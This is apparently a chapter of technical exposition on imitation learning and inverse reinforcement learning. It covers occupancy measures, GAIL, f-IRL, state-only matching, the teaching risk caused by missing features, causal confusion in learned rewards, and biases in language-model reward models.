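$$|G(\pi) - G(\pi_E)| \le \max_{s,a}|R(s,a)| \; \sum_{s,a} |\rho_\pi(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)|$$

Suppose the learner spends 0.1 of its 10 discounted visits on the wrong state-action pairs. The absolute differences between its visits and the expert's then sum to 0.2, because some pairs have a total of 0.1 too few visits and others have 0.1 too many. Under any reward between −1 and 1, the return is off by at most 0.2, so the designer doesn't have to guess which features matter.

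### Which visit counts are possible

A learner can't choose visit counts freely, since an agent has to arrive in a state before it can act there. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give the standard condition. The counts must be non-negative, and for every state $s$

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = D(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} T(s \mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a)$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. The right side adds the probability of starting in $s$ to the discounted arrivals from other states. In the five-cell world, the right-going policy reaches cell 4 from cells 3 and 5, so its visits to cell 4 should be $0.2 + 0.9 \times (0.542 + 4.311) = 4.57$, which agrees with the earlier table.

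Any set of numbers that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy, and a simple division recovers that policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')}$$

Ho and Ermon cite a theorem that no two stationary policies have the same occupancy measure. Stationary policies and valid occupancy measures therefore correspond one to one, except that an occupancy measure doesn't determine what a policy does in states it never visits. If every run in the five-cell world started in cell 3, the right-going policy would never be in cell 2, and the formula would divide zero by zero there. A policy that differed from the right-going policy only in cell 2 would have identical counts.

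Two policies with the same occupancy measure can also behave differently if one of them is not stationary. Take a mixed policy that tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide whether to always move right or always move left. Its occupancy measure is the average of the two directions' measures. For cell 4, that average combines 4.567 visits with a move right and 0.380 visits with a move left, so the formula gives a stationary policy that moves right from cell 4 with probability 0.92. An agent following the stationary policy can drift from one end of the row to the other and back, while one following the mixed policy stays at whichever end it reaches. Both policies have the same counts, and therefore the same average return under every reward.

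Matching visitation frequencies exactly is the same as copying the demonstrator's policy in every visited state, but the two approaches differ when the match is only approximate. A learner that copies actions has data only for states the demonstrator visited, so one small error can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more errors. A learner that matches visits runs its own policy and compares the states it reaches with those the demonstrator visited. *Lecture 7*, a set of slides on imitation learning (Cevher, 2025), gives bounds that reflect this difference. The bound for copying actions grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the bound for matching feature expectations grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, these factors are 100 and 10.

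Because the constraints are linear, a learner that knows the transition probabilities can find the best match with a linear program. Cevher's version maximises the worst-case advantage over the demonstrator across a class of rewards, subject to one flow constraint per state. The number of variables is the number of states plus the number of state-action pairs. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves therefore has 16,384 constraints and about 82,000 variables. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the program can't be written down without approximation.

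### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon asked which policy results if a learner first infers a reward with maximum causal entropy IRL and then trains on that reward. They let the first step consider any reward function at all, but with a penalty $\psi(R)$, the regulariser, that discourages some of them. They work with costs, which are negative rewards. In terms of rewards, the resulting policy solves

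$$\min_\pi \; \max_R \left[\sum_{s,a} \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big) R(s,a) - \psi(R)\right] - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal entropy. The inner maximisation looks for the reward that best separates the demonstrator from the learner, less the penalty for using it. It therefore acts as a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures, and the choice of $\psi$ determines which distance. The proof shows that the inferred reward and the trained policy are two halves of one saddle point: IRL finds the first half, and reinforcement learning on its output finds the second.

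Several earlier methods differ only in this penalty. If $\psi$ is constant, any mismatch makes the distance infinite, so the learner must match the occupancy measure exactly. If $\psi$ allows only weighted sums of given features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the distance becomes the gap between feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. Restricting the weights to non-negative numbers that sum to 1 gives Syed and Schapire's game, in which only the feature with the worst shortfall counts.

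With a constant penalty, the inferred rewards are again multipliers that enforce the match, now one for each state-action pair, and they need not describe a goal. For example, if the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability in every state, we can set the reward to $R(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Under the soft-maximum equations for maximum causal entropy, every state then has the value $\log \sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, and the resulting policy is exactly $\pi_E$. For the demonstrator who takes route A 80 per cent of the time, this reward is −0.22 for A and −1.61 for B, the same difference of 1.39 as before. The reward records how often the demonstrator takes each action but contains no information about why.

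### Generative adversarial imitation

Exact matching fails on real data. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations omits most state-action pairs, and a learner that matched it exactly could never try them. An exact match may also be impossible. If the only recorded run in the five-cell world starts in cell 3, the data contain no visits to cells 1 and 2, but the learner starts in one of those cells 40 per cent of the time.

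Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that leads to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal and stays finite when they don't overlap. Their algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), estimates this divergence by training a classifier, called the discriminator, against the policy. Both are neural networks. The discriminator takes a state-action pair and outputs $q(s,a)$, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator.

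1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator a little, so that $q$ rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the demonstrator's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log q(s,a)$, which is high where the discriminator mistakes the learner for the demonstrator.
4. Improve the policy on this reward with one step of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can move at once. Ho and Ermon can add a bonus for random actions here, but used it on only one task.
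5. Go back to step 1.

If the discriminator is as good as possible, then $q = \rho_\pi / (\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$. For the two routes, we can work out the reward at each stage of training:

| Learner's share of route A | $q$ for A | $q$ for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 80% (match) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
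| 90% | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The reward pushes the learner towards 80 per cent from either side. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, both routes have the same reward, so a new agent trained on it from scratch would have no reason to prefer A. The scores measure how the learner currently differs from the demonstrator, much like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. In practice the final discriminator is never perfectly flat, but the remaining variation comes from training error and arbitrary values for pairs that neither the learner nor the demonstrator visited. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) observe in *f-IRL* that the reward in methods of this kind keeps changing during training and can't train a new policy afterwards, so users discard it.

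Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid robot move. They trained the demonstrators on known costs and recorded short trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. On a scale where random behaviour is 0 and the demonstrator is 1, GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on the larger tasks, whatever the number of demonstrations. On the humanoid it performed as well as the demonstrator, while copying actions never scored above 0.6. Copying did better on one task, a simple robot arm, where it needed fewer demonstrations.

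Feature matching mostly performed nearly as well as the demonstrator on the three classic small tasks. On the ant, a four-legged robot, it consistently did worse than choosing actions at random. Ho and Ermon attribute such failures to features that can't express the true cost function, in which case the guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply.

These results date from 2016, and later researchers have replaced TRPO with more efficient algorithms. GAIL needed about as much simulated experience as it took to train the demonstrators. All the scores measure the learner's return, so they are evidence that its policy performs like the demonstrator's but not evidence about any reward.

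### When the actions are missing

Many demonstrations don't include actions. A video of traffic shows the positions of the cars but not the steering angles or the pressure on the pedals. A learner can still match the state visitation frequency $d_\pi(s)$, which gives it the same expected return as the demonstrator under every reward that depends only on the state. If the true reward also penalizes actions, such as for fuel use or motor wear, the two returns can differ even when the state frequencies match.

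Ni and colleagues match state distributions in this way, and they also want a reward that survives training. Their method, f-IRL, keeps the reward function $r_\theta(s)$ separate from the discriminator. In each round it trains a policy on the current reward, with a bonus for randomness, and then estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits each state than the learner does. It then adjusts the reward. For one choice of distance, the update is

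$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathrm{cov}\left(\sum_t \frac{d_E(s_t)}{d_\theta(s_t)},\; \sum_t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right)$$

where the covariance is over the learner's runs and $d_\theta$ is its state distribution. Runs through states that the learner visits too rarely gain reward. Once the distributions match, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the updates stop, but the reward that has built up remains. In GAIL, the discriminator's output is the reward, so it disappears along with the mismatch.

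The designer chooses which distance to minimize. Ni and colleagues derive an update for the f-divergences, a family that includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence and both directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$. Each is zero exactly when the two distributions match, so the choice matters when the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly. Suppose the demonstrator splits its time equally between places A and B and never goes to C, and the learner has only two options.

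| Learner's time | KL(demonstrator ‖ learner) | KL(learner ‖ demonstrator) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in A | infinite | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| A third each in A, B and C | 0.41 | infinite | 0.13 |

The first direction, forward KL, heavily penalises the learner for leaving out something the demonstrator did, while the second, reverse KL, heavily penalises it for doing something the demonstrator never did. If C is the edge of a cliff, reverse KL is the safer choice, though the learner then never goes to B. Under Jensen–Shannon, the distance GAIL uses, the learner would go to the cliff in this example.

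Ni and colleagues compared the methods in 2020 on four simulated walking and running robots. With a single demonstration, the forward KL version of f-IRL achieved between 82 and 94 per cent of the demonstrator's return, compared with 54 to 95 per cent for maximum entropy IRL and 49 to 94 per cent for an adversarial method called f-MAX. They then trained a new agent from scratch on the learned reward. It achieved 82 to 102 per cent of the demonstrator's return, averaged over the three distances, so the reward alone was enough to reproduce the behaviour.

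In a harder test, Ni and colleagues learned from a robot ant with four working legs, then disabled and shrank two of the legs. The policy that GAIL had learned failed on the damaged ant, with a return of −29.9. A new policy trained on f-IRL's reward had a return of 141.1, and one trained on the reward from maximum entropy IRL had 145.5. Training on the true reward gave 315.5. The learned rewards therefore transferred better than the copied policy, but they led to less than half the return of the true reward, even though f-IRL had come close to the demonstrator on the original ant. Ni and colleagues claim that f-IRL recovers a state-only true reward up to a constant. If so, the recovered reward should lead to the same optimal policy as the true reward on any robot. The experiment fell well short of that, either because the theory's assumptions didn't hold or because the training failed.

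Another option is to match transitions from one state to the next. In the five-cell world, a transition from cell 4 to cell 5 reveals that the action was "right", so transitions there contain as much information as state-action pairs. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, minimise the reverse KL divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's transitions. They first fit a model $P_E(s' \mid s)$ to the demonstrations. During training, they also fit a model of the environment and a model $b(a \mid s, s')$ that infers which action the learner took between two states. The reward is

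$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\log P_E(s' \mid s) - \log T(s' \mid s,a) + \log b(a \mid s,s')\big]$$

and a standard algorithm maximises it together with the policy's entropy. No part of the training works against another part, so it avoids the instability of adversarial methods. The reward is no more portable than GAIL's, however. At an exact match, Bayes' rule reduces the bracket to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the record of habits from the previous example.

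The method does provide a usable estimate of its own progress. Training a policy usually produces many saved versions, and researchers often use the true reward to pick the best one, but a real user of IRL doesn't have the true reward. Boborzi and colleagues instead picked the version with the lowest estimated divergence, and used comparable criteria for competing methods. With this selection, their method equalled or beat f-IRL and two others on simulated robots, except for three combinations of robot and number of demonstrations. They class f-IRL as adversarial because it uses a discriminator, and its results and those of the other adversarial method varied widely from run to run. Their method was still competitive when they used the true reward to pick versions, but most of the evidence for it comes from the more realistic comparison.

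### Matching learned features without a discriminator

More recent work has returned to feature expectations, with features that the learner finds for itself. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, use successor features, which are the expected discounted feature totals from a given state and action onwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

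Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there.

Averaged over starting states and the policy's first actions, the successor features give the feature expectation $\mu(\pi)$. Finding the reward that best separates the learner from the demonstrator then requires no discriminator, because its weights point along $w = \mu_E - \mu(\pi)$. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm uses the same weight vector, but Jain and colleagues take only one small step with a single policy before they recompute $w$. The value of an action is $\psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$, so the successor features immediately identify which actions would narrow the gap. When the feature expectations match, $w$ is zero, and again no reward remains.

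The method learns the features $\phi$ at the same time, from states alone. It can match the demonstrator's return only if the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, and Jain and colleagues admit that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information. They expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough, and offer their experiments as evidence.

They gave each method one demonstration on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated robots, and repeated the training ten times. Their method's mean normalised return was 16 per cent higher than that of the other methods. Some of those methods had access to the demonstrator's actions, which the new method did not use. The new method did almost as well with a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, while the adversarial methods got considerably worse.

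Features trained to predict the next state worked best overall. Features from a fixed, randomly initialised network did well on the four-legged robot and badly on the two other kinds, while features trained to infer actions showed the opposite pattern. Learned features don't have to be written by hand, but somebody still has to choose how to learn them, and a bad choice would be hard to notice without the true reward.

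### Why practitioners still compress

The finer the statistic, the more rewards a match protects and the more numbers the learner has to estimate. A short calculation gives an idea of the price. Suppose a learner estimates $N$ discounted counts, such as visits to $N$ cells, from $m$ complete runs. On average, the absolute errors sum to at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{m}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping this below 0.5 takes $400N$ runs in the worst case. This is an average over samples, so it is less demanding than Abbeel and Ng's bound, which must hold with high probability. The table applies it to the 128 by 128 grid with four moves per cell, divided into 64 regions, each with its own feature.

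| Statistic | Number of entries | A match protects the return under | Entries on the grid | Sufficient runs on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature expectation, with chosen or learned features | One per feature | Weighted sums of those features | 64 | 26,000 |
| State visitation frequency | One per state | Any reward that depends on the state | 16,384 | 6.6 million |
| Transition counts | One per possible pair of successive states | Any reward that depends on a state and the next one | About 65,000 | 26 million |
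| Occupancy measure | One per state-action pair | Any reward that depends on state and action | 65,536 | 26 million |

Real demonstrators visit only a small part of their environment, so the number of trajectories needed is usually much lower, though still more than the handful that GAIL needed. GAIL needs so few because its discriminator is a neural network, which gives similar scores to similar state-action pairs and so can score pairs missing from the data. The discriminator can detect only differences that the network can express, so GAIL matches the full occupancy measure in theory but an unspecified, compressed version of it in practice.

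The other reason to compress is to reduce computation. Cevher shows for the linear program that, with suitable features, a learner can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of optimal from a number of samples that grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. This result requires a strong assumption about the features, and a learner that sees only demonstrations can't directly check that the features capture everything in the true reward.

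## Policies that match because a feature is missing

A missing feature can reduce the learner's return by as much as the environment allows. Haug and colleagues illustrate this in the five-cell world with a learner that can navigate all five cells but registers only whether the agent is in the central one. The right-going demonstrator makes 0.542 discounted visits to the central cell. The mirror-image policy goes left and then alternates between cells 1 and 2, and it matches this count exactly.

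| Cell | Reward | Demonstrator's visits | Mirror-image visits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.200 | 4.311 | −4.111 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.380 | 4.567 | −4.187 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.567 | 0.380 | 4.187 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.311 | 0.200 | 4.111 |
| Return | | 6.20 | −6.20 | 12.41 |

No policy in this world has a lower return than −6.20. More demonstrations would not help, because the learner already has the central count exactly right.

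This is the worst case, and the actual result depends on how the learner chooses among the matching policies. A maximum causal entropy learner starts with 3.10 visits to the centre, far more than the demonstrator makes, so it gives the central cell a negative weight. Its reward does not distinguish left from right, so its policy treats the two directions alike and has a return of 0. The learned reward is also wrong, because it penalises a cell whose true reward is 0 and gives cells 1 and 5 the same value.

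### Differences that the learner cannot register

Haug and colleagues describe the learner's view of the world with a matrix $A$. In a state with true features $\phi(s)$, the learner registers only $A\phi(s)$, so it assigns a policy the feature expectation $A\mu(\pi)$. In the example, $A = (0\;0\;1\;0\;0)$. A policy $\pi$ matches the demonstrator exactly when

$$A\,(\mu_E - \mu(\pi)) = 0$$

The kernel of $A$ is the set of vectors that $A$ maps to zero. If the difference between two policies lies in the kernel, the learner cannot detect that difference, however large it is.

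Merging two features can have the same effect as leaving one out. Suppose a car's sensor counts the objects that the car passes closely but doesn't distinguish pedestrians from lampposts. The true features are the two separate counts, and $A = (1\;1)$ adds them up. The vector $(1, -1)$ is in the kernel of $A$, so a policy that passes seven pedestrians and three lampposts matches one that passes three pedestrians and seven lampposts. The merged count does no harm if the true reward penalises both equally, but it does a great deal of harm if the true reward penalises only passing close to pedestrians.

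### Teaching risk

The damage therefore depends on how much of the true reward lies in the kernel. Haug and colleagues call this quantity the teaching risk. They scale the true weights $w^*$ to length 1 and define

$$\text{risk}(A) = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

The risk is the length of the part of $w^*$ in the kernel. It is 0 if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner registers, and the guarantee for complete features then applies. It is 1 if the learner registers nothing that the reward depends on. In the car example, the risk is 0 if pedestrians and lampposts matter equally and about 0.71 if only pedestrians matter.

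The bound on the performance gap follows in two steps. Write $\Delta = \mu_E - \mu(\pi)$ for the difference in true feature expectations. If the match is exact, $\Delta$ lies in the kernel, so only the part of $w^*$ in the kernel contributes to $w^* \cdot \Delta$. The inequality behind Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then gives

$$|w^* \cdot \Delta| \le \text{risk}(A)\,\|\Delta\|$$

In the five-cell world, the weight vector (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) has length 1.58. Its central entry is zero, so the whole vector lies in the kernel and the risk is 1. The differences in the table form a vector of length 8.30, so the bound is also 8.30. The actual gap is 12.41/1.58 = 7.85, so the bound is nearly tight.

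A real learner matches only approximately. Theorem 1 of the paper covers this case. If the feature expectations that the learner registers differ by less than $\epsilon$, then

$$|w^* \cdot \Delta| < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \text{risk}(A)\,\text{diam}$$

Here diam is the largest distance between the true feature expectations of any two policies, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales the length of a vector perpendicular to the kernel. To prove the theorem, we split $\Delta$ into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The part inside the kernel can be as long as diam, but only the part of the reward measured by the risk acts on it. $A$ maps the perpendicular part to a vector of length at most $\epsilon$, so the perpendicular part can't be longer than $\epsilon/\sigma(A)$.

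More data and better optimisation reduce only the first term. In the example, $\sigma(A) = 1$ and the diameter is 8.30, so a learner whose central count is off by 0.1 has a bound of 8.40. A perfect match would lower the bound to 8.30.

If the learner also registers cell 5, the part of the true reward in the kernel shrinks to the weights on cells 1, 2 and 4, and the risk falls to $\sqrt{1.5/2.5} \approx 0.77$. The theorem still allows a gap of 6.43 for an exact match, but the true gap is zero, because the demonstrator's 4.311 visits to cell 5 are the most that any policy can make, and only the right-going policy makes that many. The bound is loose because it covers every direction in the kernel, including differences that no two policies in this world could produce. So although a low teaching risk is reassuring, a high one doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

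### Whether the learner could notice

The learner's one possible warning sign is that the demonstrator seems to be making mistakes unless the reward is zero everywhere. The best policies visit the central cell 4.65 times if the learner gives it a positive weight and 0.20 times if the weight is negative, but the demonstrator visits it 0.542 times.

Haug and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. However, the proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a world with finitely many states and actions, this set has flat faces and corners, so the result can fail.

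For example, if the rewards of the five cells are changed to 0, −0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the best policy goes to the centre (cell 3) and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, for a return of 6.75. A learner that registers only the centre counts 4.65 visits, the maximum, so a reward for being in the centre explains them perfectly and the demonstrator looks fully rational. But a policy that alternates between cells 3 and 2 has the same count and a return of only 2.56, so the learner may match the demonstrator exactly and still lose more than half the return.

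### Why a worse demonstration can be safer

Haug and colleagues show that a demonstrator who knows which features the learner lacks may do better by not showing its best policy. In their example with the original rewards, the alternative policy goes to the centre and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. Its return is only 2.09, but the worst policy that matches it, which alternates between cells 2 and 3, has a return of −2.09. This is much better than the −6.20 that can result from matching the best policy.

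The comparison covers only deterministic policies, but the result also holds for stochastic ones. The demonstrator's 4.65 visits to the centre are the most any policy can achieve, so every matching policy must always head for the centre and can choose freely only when it is there.

The same reasoning leads to an even safer demonstration, which the paper does not discuss. The demonstrator can go left from cell 2 and right from cells 3 and 4, so it never enters the centre after the start.

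| Demonstration | Visits to the centre | Demonstrator's return | Worst matching return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, alternate between 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Go to the centre, alternate between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |
| Never enter the centre | 0.20 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

The worst case improves from row to row because the demonstrator gives up more of its own return. If the learner were equally likely to end up with the demonstrated policy or its mirror image, the average return would be 0 in every row. So the argument for a worse demonstration applies to a demonstrator who wants to limit the worst-case loss, and it doesn't show that the learner will do better on average.

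Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) extend this idea in *Learner-aware Teaching* to learners with preferences of their own, which can represent biases, physical constraints or a mismatched view of the world. They find that a teacher who accounts for these preferences achieves significantly better results than one who simply demonstrates an optimal policy.

### Teaching the missing features

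Changing the demonstrations leaves the kernel as it was. Haug and colleagues therefore also let the teacher add features, which might mean installing a sensor in a car or telling a human learner to watch a certain quantity. If the teacher could add any feature at all, it could add the true reward itself, and the risk would drop to zero in one step. They rule this out by allowing only features from a fixed list. Their algorithm, TRGreedy, works in rounds:

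1. For each feature on the list, compute what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. Give the learner the feature that lowers the risk most.
3. Let the learner train a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, as far as it can register them.

They used grids like those of Abbeel and Ng, where each square block of cells has its own feature and a random weight. They first tested whether teaching risk predicts performance. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, they gave learners between 1 and 100 random combinations of the true features, with five learners for each number. The learners then matched an optimal demonstrator with the projection algorithm. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was large, so the bound is usually too pessimistic. Learners with a high risk did better when the discount factor was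 close to 1, because they had time to reach a distant reward and needed to locate only one.

A second experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with 25 features. A few cells had large rewards, and a few obstacles had large penalties. The learners started with five random combinations of features. In most of the 100 runs, TRGreedy first taught the feature of a high-reward block or an obstacle.

The third experiment compared TRGreedy with two other ways to choose from a list of 70 random features, over 100 random grids. TRGreedy did significantly better than picking features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with every candidate feature and picks the one with the best result, but that method takes far longer and requires the teacher to know which algorithm the learner uses.

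All of this requires a teacher who knows the true weights, since the teaching risk can't be computed without them. A learner on its own can't use the formula to find out what it is missing.

### Whether learned features solve the problem

One could object that these learners miss relevant features because a person chose their features, and that a neural network given the whole recorded state, or a camera image, could learn the relevant ones itself.

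Matching the recorded behaviour can't help if the records omit the relevant information. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25 per cent of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Conventional IRL might conclude that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors act suboptimally. A policy that matches the records would give A to a random quarter of patients. It would reproduce the treatment frequencies exactly but give 37.5 per cent of patients the wrong treatment. Optimising the learned reward would mean giving everyone B, which is wrong for 25 per cent.

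Benac and colleagues propose a way to estimate how much information is missing. They fit a single reward function to all patients, freeze it, and then look for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that make the doctors' actions look optimal. They report that the size of these adjustments is proportional to the amount of missing information. But the estimate assumes that the doctors are near-optimal, so careless treatment would also look like missing information. And the method can't detect a missing feature that never affects what the demonstrator does.

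A different problem arises when the record contains the right feature and a wrong one that always accompanies it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this in rewards learned from people's comparisons of two behaviours rather than from demonstrations. The learned reward was worse when irrelevant features correlated with the preferences, when answers were noisy, and when observations were incomplete. Policies that optimised such a reward scored highly on it but poorly on the true reward.

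Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) provide a clear test, also using comparisons, in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward scored the correct behaviour higher. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

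| Task | Measured state, training colours | Measured state, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98% | 54% | 83% | 17% |
| Push | 100% | 99% | 100% | 61% |
| Place | 100% | 83% | 98% | 46% |
| Pull | 100% | 87% | 100% | 5% |

The measured state includes each cube's size as a number, and the network often used that number. With images, where colour is much easier to pick out than size, the reward for pulling was wrong 95 per cent of the time after the swap. Accuracy on the training colours was near-perfect, so it did not reveal this problem.

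When the researchers trained on two tasks with measured states, raising the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 increased accuracy on the swapped picking task only from 57 to 69 per cent. More varied data helped more. The larger cube is red in two tasks and blue in the other two, and training on images from all four together raised accuracy after the swap to between 53 and 87 per cent. Adding a stated reason to each comparison ("the cube is larger") raised it to at least 96 per cent. Like a taught feature in TRGreedy, the reason identifies which difference matters. But the researchers built the perfect correlation into the data and generated the reasons automatically, so the experiment shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

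Size and colour can't be told apart in the training data, so a policy that matches one feature also matches the other. The learned reward is wrong, but the policy works as long as the cubes keep their colours. The error has no effect until someone uses the reward in another environment. A missing feature is worse because it can ruin the policy in the original environment.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for IRL itself. It applied maximum entropy IRL with a neural network to a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee. The state consists of 19 numbers, and each user cares about only some of them, such as the distance to a laptop. A network that received the users' instructions along with the demonstrations still learned to depend on irrelevant numbers. The researchers then had a large language model read each instruction and mark the relevant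 numbers, and they penalised the learned reward for changing when noise altered the others. Without this penalty, the network needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. On a real robot, choosing the trajectory with the highest learned reward lost 45 per cent less true reward with the penalty, or 59 per cent less if the marks were perfect.

Deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant worked poorly when the marks came from the language model. When instructions were vague, the model missed about 9 per cent of the relevant numbers. A deleted number is a missing feature, so this remedy can create the problem that Haug and colleagues describe. Wrong marks do less harm with the penalty, because the network can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

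Features from large pretrained networks can also group things in the wrong way. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used IRL to teach a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class, then gave it new objects. Image features put a broomstick close to the paintbrush and text features put a toothbrush close to it, but both put modelling clay, which belongs in the bag, far away. *GIFT* then used a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, e.g. "pack art supplies", and match the new objects to the old ones on that basis. With this matching, the learned reward picked the preferred behaviour more often than with the next best method, by 7 per cent on two simpler tasks and by 20 per cent on two harder ones. The method depends on the language model guessing the purpose correctly, and the experiments gave the model clean descriptions of the objects.

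The most widely used learned rewards are the reward models that score a language model's answers during training. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The choices of four reward models differed from those of most human judges in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. The added traits correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A likely source is a slight imbalance in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Further training on examples where the rewritten answer loses reduced the disagreement to 32.5 per cent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also reports biases in state-of-the-art reward models and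 mitigates only some of them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting the biases in such a reward one at a time shifts optimisation pressure to others. It cites a finding that a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's bias towards flattery, or only its bias towards length, produces answers that are both more flattering and longer. It also points out that part of the correlation between length and reward is genuine, because longer answers often contain more information. Removing the effect of length entirely would discard that part too.

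## What visit counts leave out: actions, order and variation between runs

A learner can register every state, match the demonstrator's visit counts exactly, and still get the behaviour wrong. Visit counts are averaged over time steps and runs, so they don't show which events happened in the same run and give little information about their order. Counts of states alone also don't show which actions were taken.

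### Actions with the same result

Suppose a delivery robot goes through a door at every step. It can turn the handle or ram the door, and either way it is in the next room one step later. The recorded state is only the robot's position. The demonstrator always turns the handle, and the true reward is 0 for turning the handle and −1 for ramming. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the demonstrator's return is 0, while a robot that rams every door has a return of −10. Both move between the same rooms in the same order, so they have the same state visitation frequencies and the same transition counts.

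In the five-cell world, each transition revealed the action because left and right led to different cells. Here the transition leaves two possibilities open. Boborzi and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Yang and others, which found that the gap between matching with and without actions comes from these leftover possibilities. If we scale the counts to sum to 1, the chain rule for the KL divergence gives

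$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,a,s')\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,s')\,\|\,\rho_E(s,s')\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(b_\pi(a \mid s,s')\,\|\,b_E(a \mid s,s')\big)\big]$$

Here $b(a \mid s,s')$ is the probability that a transition from $s$ to $s'$ came from action $a$, for the learner ($b_\pi$) or the demonstrator ($b_E$). A state-only learner can reduce the first term on the right to zero, but it has no data about the second.

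In the state-only method that Boborzi and colleagues propose, the reward for an action includes $\log b_\pi(a \mid s,s')$, and the entropy bonus contributes $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. At the door, these two terms cancel for any split between turning the handle and ramming, so training doesn't push the robot towards the handle, and the robot keeps whatever split it started with.

Recording either the actions or their effects fixes this. If the state included the condition of the door, ramming it would lead to a different state, and the visit counts would no longer match. So state-only matching misses only harm that does not change the recorded state.

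### Order

Many tasks have steps that must happen in a fixed order, such as picking up a tool before using it. Discounted visit counts reflect order only weakly. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that visits A at step 0 and B at step 1 has counts of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the reverse order swaps them. Methods that compare videos frame by frame usually weight all frames equally, which removes even this information about order.

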